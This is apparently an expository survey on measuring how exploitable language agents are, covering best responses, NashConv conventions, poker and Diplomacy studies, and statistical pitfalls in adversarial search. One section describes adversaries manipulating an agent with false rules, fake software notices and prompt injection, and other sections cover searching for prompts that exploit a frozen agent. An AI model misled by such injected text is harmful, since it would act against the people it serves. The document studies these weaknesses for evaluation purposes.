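# Measuring how exploitable reinforcement-learned language agents are when their moves are free text

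## Best responses, self-play and the definition of exploitability

In game theory, exploitability is the amount a player stands to lose against the opponent best suited to beat it. Poker researchers have long used it to judge their programs, because a program can beat every opponent it has faced and still have an undiscovered weakness. The same concern now applies to language agents. A language agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text) that acts in a game or task by writing, with other players reading some of what it writes. Examples include software that haggles over a price, bluffs at poker or argues about who the traitor is in a party game.

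Several research groups now train language agents through self-play, which gives little direct evidence of how the agents would do against other opponents. In a small game, a computer can calculate this exactly. That isn't possible when the moves are free text, so researchers instead train an adversary, search for prompts that beat the agent, test it against unfamiliar opponents, or reduce language to a few strategic intents. All of these methods are substitutes for calculating exploitability exactly, so this section defines exploitability first.

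### Policies, rewards and self-play

Murphy (2024), in the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which an agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and a reward function scores the result. The agent's policy gives a probability to each possible move in each situation. For a language agent, the policy is the model together with any instructions it runs under. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Ding (2026), in a Princeton dissertation also called *Reinforcement Learning*, sums up the approach as specifying what the agent should aim for and leaving the behaviour to the training.

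In a game, much of an agent's environment is the other player, and in self-play that player is a copy of the agent. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) uses the term for running an algorithm against copies of itself, the method behind famous programs for backgammon and Go. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. One model plays both seats, and an instruction tells it which seat it holds. On each turn the model writes a complete response, including its reasoning, and the software extracts the move. When the game ends, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The training step then makes the winning seat's text more probable and the losing seat's text less so. Because some seats are better than others, the method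 subtracts the running average reward for that seat in that game before this update, so a win from a bad seat counts for more.

The purpose of *SPIRAL* was better general reasoning, and on that score it did well: one small model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Whether the model also became hard to beat is a separate matter. Every reward in the loop comes from a game against the model's current self, and nothing in the loop goes looking for the opponent that would hurt it most. (When self-play nevertheless ends in unbeatable play is a question with a theory of its own.)

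### The value of a game and its equilibrium

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. The target is the agent being examined, and u(π, σ) is its average payoff per game when it plays policy π and its opponent plays policy σ. The opponent's average payoff is then −u(π, σ).

Suppose the target has to commit to a policy, and the opponent may then pick the most damaging reply. The cautious thing for the target is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite zero-sum game the order of commitment makes no difference, as long as players may randomise. If the opponent has to commit first, and chooses well, the target can secure exactly the same amount. That amount is the value of the game, v:

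v = max over π of [ min over σ of u(π, σ) ] = min over σ of [ max over π of u(π, σ) ]

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, but in Kuhn poker the player who acts first loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand, even when both players play perfectly.

When both sides play policies that secure the value, neither can gain by changing its own policy alone. A set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) has a loose gloss that is easy to remember: equilibria are "the best responses to the best responses". In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Equilibrium play has a special standing in two-player zero-sum games because, as Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, note, it gives the best available guarantee against whoever turns up. (*OpenSpiel*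 is the documentation of a DeepMind software library of games and learning algorithms, and many of the papers in this field borrow its definitions.)

### Best response and exploitability

A best response to the target is the policy that earns the most against it. In a zero-sum game that is the same as the policy that costs the target the most:

BR(π) = the σ that makes u(π, σ) smallest

The exploitability of the target is how far its payoff against that opponent falls below the value of the game:

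e(π) = v − u(π, BR(π))

This number is never negative, since v is the highest worst-case payoff any policy can guarantee. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy.

The best responder's only special advantage is that it knows the target's policy, meaning the probability of each action in every situation. It does not know the target's hidden cards or next random choice. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) are careful to keep this limit when they build an artificial best responder for poker in *Approximate Exploitability*, because an opponent that could see the target's cards would win more than any legal opponent could.

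Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, a tie 0. The opponent has three pure replies:

| Reply | Wins against | Loses against | Average payoff to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | rock, 0.5 | scissors, 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Rock | scissors, 0.2 | paper, 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | paper, 0.3 | rock, 0.5 | −0.2 |

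A mixture of replies earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so no mixture beats +0.3. The best response is to play paper every time. The target then averages −0.3 in a game whose value is 0, so its exploitability is 0.3 per game.

Exploitability judges a player by its worst possible opponent, since nobody knows in advance whom the player will meet. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scores self-play policies by their worst-case return for this reason, because the training run contains no information about the eventual adversary. The definition also depends heavily on the game being zero-sum. Where the players' interests partly agree, the reply that earns the opponent most may leave the target better off as well, and exploitability needs a different treatment.

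### NashConv, and why published figures disagree

Most papers do not report e(π) for a single policy. They report a figure for a pair of policies, one per seat. The usual one is NashConv, the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [ u₁(BR(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂) ] + [ u₂(π₁, BR(π₁)) − u₂(π₁, π₂) ]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of the two players. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best responders' winnings. This equals e(π₁) + e(π₂), the sum of the two exploitabilities. Because of the cancellation, a program can compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game. This is useful because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, finding the value is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy.

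Papers define exploitability differently. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. When one agent fills both seats, this is the agent's average exploitability over the two. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the undivided sum exploitability. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, also start from the undivided sum and treat exploitability and NashConv as synonyms, but then divide by twice the payoff range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game. In rock-paper-scissors that range is 2, so they would divide by 4.

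The lopsided player from the example shows how much this matters. Pair it once with a copy of itself and once with a player who chooses each move a third of the time:

| Convention | Lopsided player and its copy | Lopsided player and an equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over both players | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sum divided by two | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Sum divided by twice the payoff range | 0.15 | 0.075 |

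Every cell has the same lopsided player, and an opponent who knows its habits wins 0.3 per game from it. The published exploitability figure could still be anything from 0.075 to 0.6.

After scaling by the payoff range, the figure can never exceed 0.5, because the sum of the two gains can never exceed that range. Nie and colleagues count a game as solved when a model proposes a pair of strategies that scores below 0.10. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it is a fifth of the possible maximum. In rock-paper-scissors, a pair could pass even if its two strategies together give away nearly 0.4 per game.

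A more misleading difference is which player receives the score. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), which asked language models to choose strategies in auctions and similar games, defines a strategy's exploitability as what its owner could gain by changing it while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. When the lopsided player faces the equilibrium player, the lopsided player scores 0, because every move averages 0 against an even mixture. The equilibrium player scores 0.3, because it could earn that much by switching to paper. The sum over both players agrees with NashConv, but the individual scores identify the wrong agent as vulnerable.

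Differing units also make results harder to compare. Poker papers often use milliblinds per hand, thousandths of the compulsory opening bet. Researchers reproducing earlier results for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) first had to convert them to one measure, because some were reported as exploitability and others as NashConv, some of them in milliblinds. Papers still differ. *NashPG* (2025) reports exploitability and *NashDreamer* (2026) reports NashConv, though both use the OpenSpiel routine for their exact calculations, so a reader has to halve the *NashDreamer* figures to compare the two. For a single frozen agent, one whose weights and instructions stay fixed while an opponent prepares, the plain e(π) is the least ambiguous figure, provided the author also gives the seat and the stakes.

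### Losing, straying from equilibrium and breaking rules

Losing to a strong player is evidence that the target is exploitable, but weak evidence of how exploitable it is. If the target loses 0.1 on average to some opponent in a game of value 0, its exploitability is at least 0.1. It could be far higher, and the opponent who would reveal this need not be strong in general. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, yet it is the best response to the lopsided player, who plays rock too often. The equilibrium player, whom nobody can exploit, wins nothing on average against the same player.

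Match results can also understate exploitability in real experiments. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a small poker variant, with a standard reinforcement-learning method called A2C. They then matched it against a near-equilibrium player produced by CFR+, an algorithm that converges on equilibrium. That player won 0.72 per game. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, so the near-equilibrium player won only about 30 percent of what a best responder could have won. A player choosing legal moves at random had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was, if anything, slightly easier to exploit than random play, which the match result did not show.

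*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compares language models by the chips they win or lose over 100 games against conventional poker programs. Most of the models lost, especially the small open ones. A loss suggests a real weakness, though luck matters a good deal over so few games. Breaking even would be little evidence that a model is hard to exploit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to profit from weak opponents, and includes a match against an equilibrium policy to check that the agent has kept its basic strength. This is a reasonable check on competence, since some poker mistakes lose chips even against an equilibrium player, but it doesn't bound exploitability, because other mistakes lose chips only against an opponent who exploits them.

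Distance from equilibrium is also a poor proxy, because it can overstate exploitability. Exploitability measures lost payoff, however far the probabilities have moved. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks rock 34 percent of the time and the other moves 33 percent each has left the equilibrium, but its exploitability is only 0.01. If we add a fourth move, "stone", with exactly the same payoffs as rock, an equilibrium player who always says "stone" instead of "rock" behaves differently in a third of its games but still has an exploitability of zero. In longer games, a player can also have absurd plans for positions that its own moves never let arise, without losing anything. Cases like "stone" are the norm for language agents, because the same offer can be worded in endless ways.

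Breaking a safety rule is also different from being exploitable. Suppose a developer forbids an agent to insult people, and an opponent provokes it into an insult during a hand of poker. If the insult does not affect who wins the chips, it does not change the agent's exploitability. An agent that accepts the first offer in every negotiation breaks no rule but is easy to exploit. Some conduct that looks bad outside a game is necessary inside it, since a poker player who never bluffs gives its opponents information about its hand. The two kinds of failure coincide only when the payoff counts the violation, as when a tester awards the attacker a point for each forbidden reply. Exploitability then measures how much more often the best attacker would succeed against the agent than against the best possible defender.

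### A player that wins almost every game

If a player in a game of value 0 meets a hundred opponents equally often, beats ninety-nine of them every time and always loses to the last, its average payoff is 0.98. Its exploitability is 1, the maximum, because exploitability depends only on the worst opponent. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, in which a strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move.

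The objection is sound if exploitability is supposed to rank players by general skill, but it has less force if the aim is to measure how exposed a player is. The clever line may be hard to find, but once somebody has found it, repeating it takes little effort, and the player will lose every time until its policy changes. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard the line is to find, so Timbers and colleagues propose also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. This would distinguish the strong chess program from the one that resigns.

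They also found a player of roughly this kind in their own Go agent, which was built on the recipe of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won all its test games against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. An adversary trained specifically against the agent learned to beat it reliably. Giving the agent more search per move made the adversary take much longer to train, but it still succeeded at every setting. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full and then let both sides pass. The software's scoring leaves dead stones on the board, which gave the adversary the win. Human players would have removed those stones and awarded the game to the agent. Whether that is a flaw in the agent or in the scoring is open to argument, but the exploitability calculation uses only the software's payoffs, and by those the agent had lost.

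## Why the best response cannot be computed when moves are free text

In a small game, a program can find the exact best response to a frozen target by working backward from the end of the game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard procedure, using poker as an example. The program needs a complete list of the responder's possible moves, the target's probability for every move it might make, and the payoff at every ending. Free text makes the list too long to work through and the probabilities unavailable, and in some games it also makes the payoffs unclear.

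### Working backward through a finite game

The best responder cannot see the target's cards, so it has to choose one move for each information set, which is a group of all the situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, "I hold the queen and the target has bet" is one information set. It contains two situations, because the target may hold the jack or the king.

For each ending, the program works out how likely the deal and the target's choices are to lead there, which Johanson and colleagues call the reach probability. It multiplies each payoff by its reach probability and adds the results for situations that the responder can't tell apart. Then it works back up the game tree. Where the target moves or cards are dealt, it adds up the values below, and where the responder moves, it keeps the move with the highest value. The value at the first move is the best responder's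 average winnings, and the moves the program kept are the best response.

Suppose the target always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack, and the responder holds the queen. The target is equally likely to hold either card, so the reach probabilities are 0.5 for the king and 0.25 for the jack. Each player has already put in one chip, and calling costs one more. Calling is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and folding is worth 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75, so the responder should call. If the target bluffed with the jack less than a third of the time, the responder should fold. The right move depends on how often the target bets with each card, so the program needs exact probabilities.

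Computing an exact best response requires visiting every situation in the game once. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10^17 situations, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that a machine handling three billion a second would need ten years. They cut this to 76 processor-days with shortcuts that leave the answer unchanged. One shortcut treats suits as interchangeable until later cards make a difference, which is valid only if the target plays the same way in positions that differ only by a swap of suits. No-limit hold'em, which allows bets of any size, has around 10^160 decision points. *DeepStack* (2017), the report on a no-limit program that beat professional players, says an exact best response is still out of reach for that game.

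### What fails when the moves are messages

A language agent's move is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the probability of a message as a product, with each token's probability depending on the context c and the tokens before it:

p(w₁ … w_L | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(w_L | c, w₁ … w_(L−1))

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens, or roughly a sentence. Two turns give 10^200 possible sequences, far more than the decision points in no-limit hold'em. Computing the best response by working backward requires a value for every sequence.

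Almost all of these messages are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to check. If only ten continuations made sense at each token, there would still be 10^20 sensible messages, and a machine checking three billion a second would need about a thousand years for one turn. A tester also cannot safely ignore the gibberish, because the best response is the best of all legal opponents, and that opponent may write nonsense if nonsense makes the target play badly.

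Poker researchers could shrink their game because its rules make some positions exactly equivalent, but language has no such rules. "I can't go below 60" and "60 is my lowest price" mean the same thing, yet a language model may accept one and haggle over the other. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built agents for a party game in which hidden werewolves try to deceive the villagers. They consider it impractical to treat every utterance as a separate action, and warn that an agent that plays perfectly within a limited set of utterances may be easy to exploit with an utterance outside that set.

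*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) limited each player in a dialogue to a short menu of instructions, such as four tones of voice in a fruit-trading game. A solver could then calculate a NashConv, which averaged 0.009 in that game. This is small, but it measures only what players could gain by switching to other instructions on the menu. It also depends on payoffs that a second language model estimated from the dialogue.

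The target's probabilities are a separate problem. With access to the model's weights, a tester can use the product formula to find the probability of any one reply. But working backward also requires totals, such as the probability of all the replies that accept an offer, and nobody can list all those replies. Testers have to estimate the totals by sampling replies and counting, which adds error. If the target writes out private reasoning before it moves, even the probability of a single visible move is a sum over every train of thought that could have led to it. In the Kuhn poker example, the responder would have to estimate the 0.5 and the 0.25. The search method of Timbers and colleagues needs exact values for these beliefs about hidden cards, which they list as a shortcoming.

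If the software limits message length and the number of turns, the game is still finite. It therefore has a value and a best response exists, but finding that response is difficult.

### What a successful search proves

Once the target is frozen, it behaves like part of the environment, much as a shuffled deck does. Looking for a best response then becomes a learning problem with a single learner, as Timbers and colleagues and *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, both point out. The learner can be a model in training or a program that rewrites prompts. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, do the latter. They look for prompts that make an attacker earn as much as possible from a frozen agent in bargaining games and auctions, and they write the goal as a maximum over a set of attacker policies. That set is much smaller than the set of all legal opponents,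 and the search tries only a few of its members. The result can still support a firm conclusion:

1. The best response is the legal policy that leaves the target with the lowest average payoff.
2. The opponent found by the search, σ̂, is a legal policy. It saw only what a player may see and made only moves that a player may make.
3. The target therefore does at least as well against σ̂ as against the best response, so u(π, σ̂) ≥ u(π, BR(π)).
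4. Exploitability is v − u(π, BR(π)), so it is at least v − u(π, σ̂).

Any opponent that wins therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, however the tester found that opponent. As with NashConv, the tester doesn't need to know v. If the two players swap seats after each game, the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the target's average exploitability over the two seats. In bargaining, the attacker's profit need not equal the target's loss, so the search gives a lower bound on what an opponent could earn.

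An upper bound would require showing that no legal opponent can win more than some amount. A failed search shows only that the opponents it tried did not win more. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. They think the adversary, which started from scratch, never won a game against the later agent and so had nothing to learn from. The fully trained agent still could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level five, so there were opponents at least as good as the agent. Treating the failed search as an upper bound would have made the agent look nearly unexploitable.

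### Choosing among many opponents

The second premise fails if the opponent gets information it shouldn't have. The lower bound can also fail when the tester picks the best of many opponents and reports the same score used to pick it.

Suppose the target is unbeatable in a game of value 0, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1. A tester tries 50 prompts for 20 games each. Every prompt has a true average of 0, but a 20-game average is typically off by about 0.22 in one direction or the other, and the luckiest of the 50 will usually win about 15 of its 20 games. Its average is then about +0.5, so a target with no weakness appears to have an exploitability of at least 0.5. This is selection bias. The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than the true score of the best candidate:

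E[ max over i of ŝᵢ ] ≥ max over i of E[ ŝᵢ ]

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the opponent on one set of games and scoring it on another. In this example, the chosen prompt would average 0 on fresh games. Wang and colleagues do this, ranking candidate prompts by average profit during the search and then playing the winner for 20 new episodes. Choosing a lucky prompt over a better one makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. But the bias returns if researchers run ten complete searches, replay each winner on fresh games and report only the highest result. Playing more games per candidate also helps, since at 2,000 games each the luckiest of the 50 would average only about 0.05.

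### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers had to use restricted responders well before anyone tested language agents this way. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, which looks one move ahead. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the target could hold and updates these probabilities from the target's known strategy after every action. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the target would fold, and otherwise assumes both players will check or call until the end. It then makes the move with the highest expected winnings. When the target's strategy can only be sampled, Lisý and Bowling draw a new sample for the target's actual move, because the responder would otherwise learn something about that move in advance.

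The best three entrants to the 2016 computer poker competition were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet). Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested, including two of those three, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75.

The responder's winnings depended heavily on which bets it could make. The table gives those winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, against two programs. One, Hyperborean 2013, was a competition entry from the University of Alberta. The other kept exact track of its cards but was built around only a few bet sizes.

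| Responder's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Program with exact cards |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds only | 4,040 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 2,403 |

Against the poker program Hyperborean, a local best response with 56 bet sizes in every round won less than one that could only fold or call. More options could never reduce a true best responder's winnings, because it could ignore them. Local best response bets greedily and too early, and Lisý and Bowling found that it won much more when they made it wait before betting. *DeepStack* reports the same effect and explains that waiting lets the pot grow, so the target's later mistakes cost more. Timbers and colleagues criticize the method because its results vary dramatically with the choice of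 bets.

The program with exact cards is closer to a language agent's situation. An exact best response limited to the four actions the program had planned for won 90 per hand. Local best response lost 536 with the same four actions, which gives no useful bound, but won 2,403 with bet sizes the program had not planned for. A tester who used only the planned actions would have missed nearly all of the program's weakness. Xu and colleagues see the same danger in utterances from outside an agent's limited set.

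### Sampled best response in Diplomacy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) studies a game with a very large set of moves, even though none of them involve language. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of shifting alliances on a map of Europe. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but this version forbids messages. All players move their units at the same time, and each turn has between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of moves.

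Their sampled best response looks only one turn ahead. It samples a limited number of candidate moves from a policy and a few possible responses from the other players, then uses a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position is. It plays the candidate with the best average estimate. To measure exploitability, they put one exploiter in a game with six copies of the target agent. An equally good player would win about 14 percent of the time, and the strongest exploiters won 48 percent.

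The bounds varied a good deal with the exploiter's resources. Against one network, an exploiter that drew its candidate moves from a model of human play gave a lower bound of 0.008 with one sample of the opponents' moves and 0.129 with four. An exploiter that also used the target's own networks gave 0.160 with one sample and 0.341 with four. Since the bounds were still rising at four samples, 0.341 is unlikely to be close to the true exploitability. Measured progress also depended on the exploiter, as the weaker one won less as training went on, while the strongest exploit hardly changed.

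Anthony and colleagues warn that an agent could score well on the weaker measure and still be bad at Diplomacy. For example, six copies of the agent could play moves fixed in advance and join forces against anyone who departed from them, so a lone exploiter would do badly. This can't happen in a two-player game, where the target has no copies of itself to help it.

### Which messages count as legal moves

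The rules of poker and Diplomacy define what a legal opponent may do, but the designer of a text game has to decide which messages to allow. Lying about one's own position is normal in bargaining, as bluffing is in poker. An opponent could also lie about the rules, for example by claiming that the deadline is one turn earlier than it is, or write text that looks like a notice from the game software. Text that a model mistakes for an instruction from its operator is called prompt injection. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Warmth, dominance and planning mattered much as they do in negotiations between people, but prompt injection was also a useful tactic, and established negotiation theory doesn't adequately explain it.

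An invented target shows what is at stake. It plays rock-paper-scissors after reading one message from its opponent. If it ignored messages it would choose each move a third of the time, but some messages influence it:

| Messages allowed | Target's response to the most damaging message | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One third each | Any | 0 |
| Claims about one's own move ("I'll play rock") | Paper 60%, others 20% each | Scissors | 0.4 |
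| Also false rules ("rock beats paper today") | Rock 80%, others 10% each | Paper | 0.7 |
| Also fake software notices ("you must play rock") | Always rock | Paper | 1 |

The target's weights and prompt are the same in every row, and so is the value of the game, because a player who ignores all messages and chooses evenly still averages 0. In any two-player zero-sum game where talk doesn't affect the payoffs directly, allowing more kinds of message can therefore raise the target's exploitability but never lower it. An opponent that wins with only mild messages also gives a valid lower bound under looser rules, but one that relies on fake notices gives no bound for a game that forbids them.

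An opponent can also write fake notices that look as if they came from the game software. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) formally models everything an agent observes as a string of text. If the software puts its own notices and the opponent's words into that string without marking which is which, even a perfect player can't always know what to ignore. The value of the game may then change, and part of the loss is due to the interface.

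Wang and colleagues allow any tactic that raises the attacker's score, including deception and anything resembling prompt injection, because a real adversary would use it. They exclude episodes in which a player's output can't be turned into a valid action, so an attacker gains nothing by provoking the target into a malformed reply. If such a reply counted as a forfeit, the attacker might gain a great deal. Allowing all such tactics suits tests of an agent that will deal with strangers, but it can hide differences in strategic skill, because one injection that works on every target would make them all look maximally exploitable. Testers who want to measure both overall exploitability and strategic weakness can run the search with and without injection and report the two results separately.

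## Exact exploitability in small games

When a game has a short list of moves, a tester can ask the language model what it does in every situation, record how often it gives each answer, and calculate the best response to those frequencies, without having to search for an opponent. The calculation is exact, but the frequencies come from a limited number of answers, which tends to make the model look more exploitable than it is.

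### From a model's answers to a best response

For Kuhn poker, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the information sets. Kuhn poker has 12, because each player has two points at which it may have to act and can hold any of three cards at each.
2. Write a prompt for each information set and give it to the model many times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Count the answers to get frequencies, such as how often the model bets a jack when it acts first.
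4. Treat those frequencies as the target's policy and calculate the best response to it, once for each seat.
5. Average the responder's winnings over the two seats.

Step 3 produces 12 numbers, each the probability of betting, or of calling if the opponent has already bet. *AlphaExploitem* uses the same format for its practice opponents, including this one, which always bets its jacks.

| Card | First to act | Opponent has checked | Opponent has bet | Player checked, then opponent bet |
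|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| King | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This player bets only with a jack, so a responder with the queen or king should call and win two chips. If the player acts first and checks, it holds the queen or the king. A responder with the jack should then bet, because the queen always folds and the king always calls. Betting loses half a chip on average, whereas checking loses a whole chip. The same analysis of the remaining choices shows that the responder wins an average of 1/2 chip per hand when acting second and 1/3 when acting first. Averaged over the two positions, the player's exploitability is 5/12, or about 0.42 chips per hand.

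In a game this small, step 4 can be done by brute force. Each player has only 2^6 = 64 pure strategies, and a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tries them all. One of the learning algorithms there treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the betting had revealed, and it stopped improving before it reached equilibrium. A responder that made this mistake against the player in the table would not notice that the player's bets reveal when it holds the jack.

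Exact best responses can still be computed in slightly larger games. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) compute them at every checkpoint while training their own agents on Leduc poker, which has 468 information sets per player, and a one-die version of Liar's Dice, which has 512. With a language model, step 2 takes most of the compute, since 100 answers at each of Leduc's 936 information sets would require 93,600 calls to the model.

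### Why the estimate is too high

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins 1 if the choices match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. A perfect player chooses heads half the time and has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose a tester samples n answers from such a player and finds that a share p̂ of them are heads. The best response to that sample appears to win |2p̂ − 1| per game. A sample with too many heads and a sample with too many tails both push this number above zero, so the errors don't cancel. The average is approximately

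√(2 / (πn)) ≈ 0.8 / √n

With 100 answers, a perfect player has an apparent exploitability of about 0.08, and with 10,000 answers about 0.008. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many answers. The same selection bias makes the luckiest of 50 prompts look good, but here the tester chooses among replies. In longer games, the responder chooses at every information set, and each choice can fit the noise in the sample.

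The remedy is also the same. The tester splits the answers at each information set in half, finds the best response to the first half, and calculates what that response wins against the second half. Against a perfect matching-pennies player, this score averages zero. In Kuhn poker, the score is also correct on average for the chosen response, because a hand passes through each information set at most once and the samples at different information sets are independent.

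Splitting the answers has a cost when the target has a slight weakness, since the first half may point to the wrong reply. The table shows the average result of each method with 100 answers:

| True share of heads | True exploitability | Same answers used twice | Answers split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The split estimate is too low on average for the 55 percent player, so it is a cautious lower bound. A single estimate can still be far from the true value, because a score based on 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.14. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two results reduces this error without bringing back the upward bias.

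### Strategies that a model writes out

Nie and colleagues avoid sampling error by asking the model, Qwen3.5-9B, to state its policy directly. They give it the payoff table of a zero-sum game, and it writes down the probability of each move for both players. Software then calculates the exact exploitability of the two strategies. The payoffs are random whole numbers, so the model cannot have seen the games before.

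The untrained model was perfect on well-known textbook games. On the random games, it solved 34 percent of those with two moves per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even under the lenient threshold of 0.10. A player that always played the single move with the best worst case would have solved 72, 74 and 28 percent, respectively.

These figures count a game as solved if any of four answers passed. That shows whether the model can produce a good strategy, but an opponent would face only one answer. The model's first answers solved none of the five-move games. Nie and colleagues then trained it on solutions to games with two or three moves, which raised its success on five-move games to 61 percent with four attempts and 33 percent with one. Rewarding it for low exploitability gave 37 and 21 percent, and the four-attempt figure ranged from 14 to 58 percent across three runs.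 Formatting also affected the scores. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved about 1 percent of the games, but the software could read only 8 percent of its answers, so its score is weak evidence about the quality of its strategies.

Random play can also have low exploitability. Kempinski and colleagues prompted Llama-2-70B repeatedly and used the frequencies of its answers as its strategy, much as in the procedure above. One of their games was Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. The model spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 possible divisions, but chose bad ones slightly more often. The two divisions it chose most often left two battlefields empty and could never win. Its exploitability was still low, because no single reply does very well against a nearly even mixture.

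They then put the model inside a program that repeatedly asked it to improve on earlier strategies. When the model had to beat only the most recent strategy, the strategies cycled and exploitability ended at 1, the maximum in this game. When it had to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones, exploitability ended at 0.22. These scores measure the model and the program together, so they don't show how the model would play if prompted directly.

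### Small poker

Studies of language models in small poker games tend to measure things other than exploitability. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports how often models bet each card in Kuhn poker, and *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports chips won and lost. An exact figure for Kuhn poker would take little compute, since 1,000 answers at each of the 12 information sets would require only 12,000 short prompts.

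*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports exact exploitability for programs written by a language model. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and revised programs that choose moves by simulating how a game might continue. Programs advanced by winning games, and the researchers calculated exploitability only afterwards, as an average over the players.

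Improving the search method alone made the programs much less exploitable for the same amount of computing. In Leduc poker, the new search with 100 simulations per move was less exploitable than a standard search with 1,000. The best combination of components had an exploitability of 0.91, compared with 2.37 for random play (half the NashConv that Timbers and colleagues reported for it).

One addition, which guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their earlier actions, raised the programs' exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can choose actions that mislead the program about its cards.

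These results don't measure how well Gemini itself would play poker. The programs read the position as data, so the wording of a prompt cannot affect them. But language agents probably share the weakness in guessing hidden cards, because an agent that draws conclusions from what its opponent says can be misled by words as well as by bets.

### Distance from equilibrium in negotiation

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop abstract, describes tests of language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, where equilibria can be calculated. The tests compare the models' play with the equilibrium and match them against rational and adversarial opponents. The abstract, which gives no figures, reports that the models concede too much, give way to pressure and often reach outcomes that waste value, and concludes that their strategies are exploitable.

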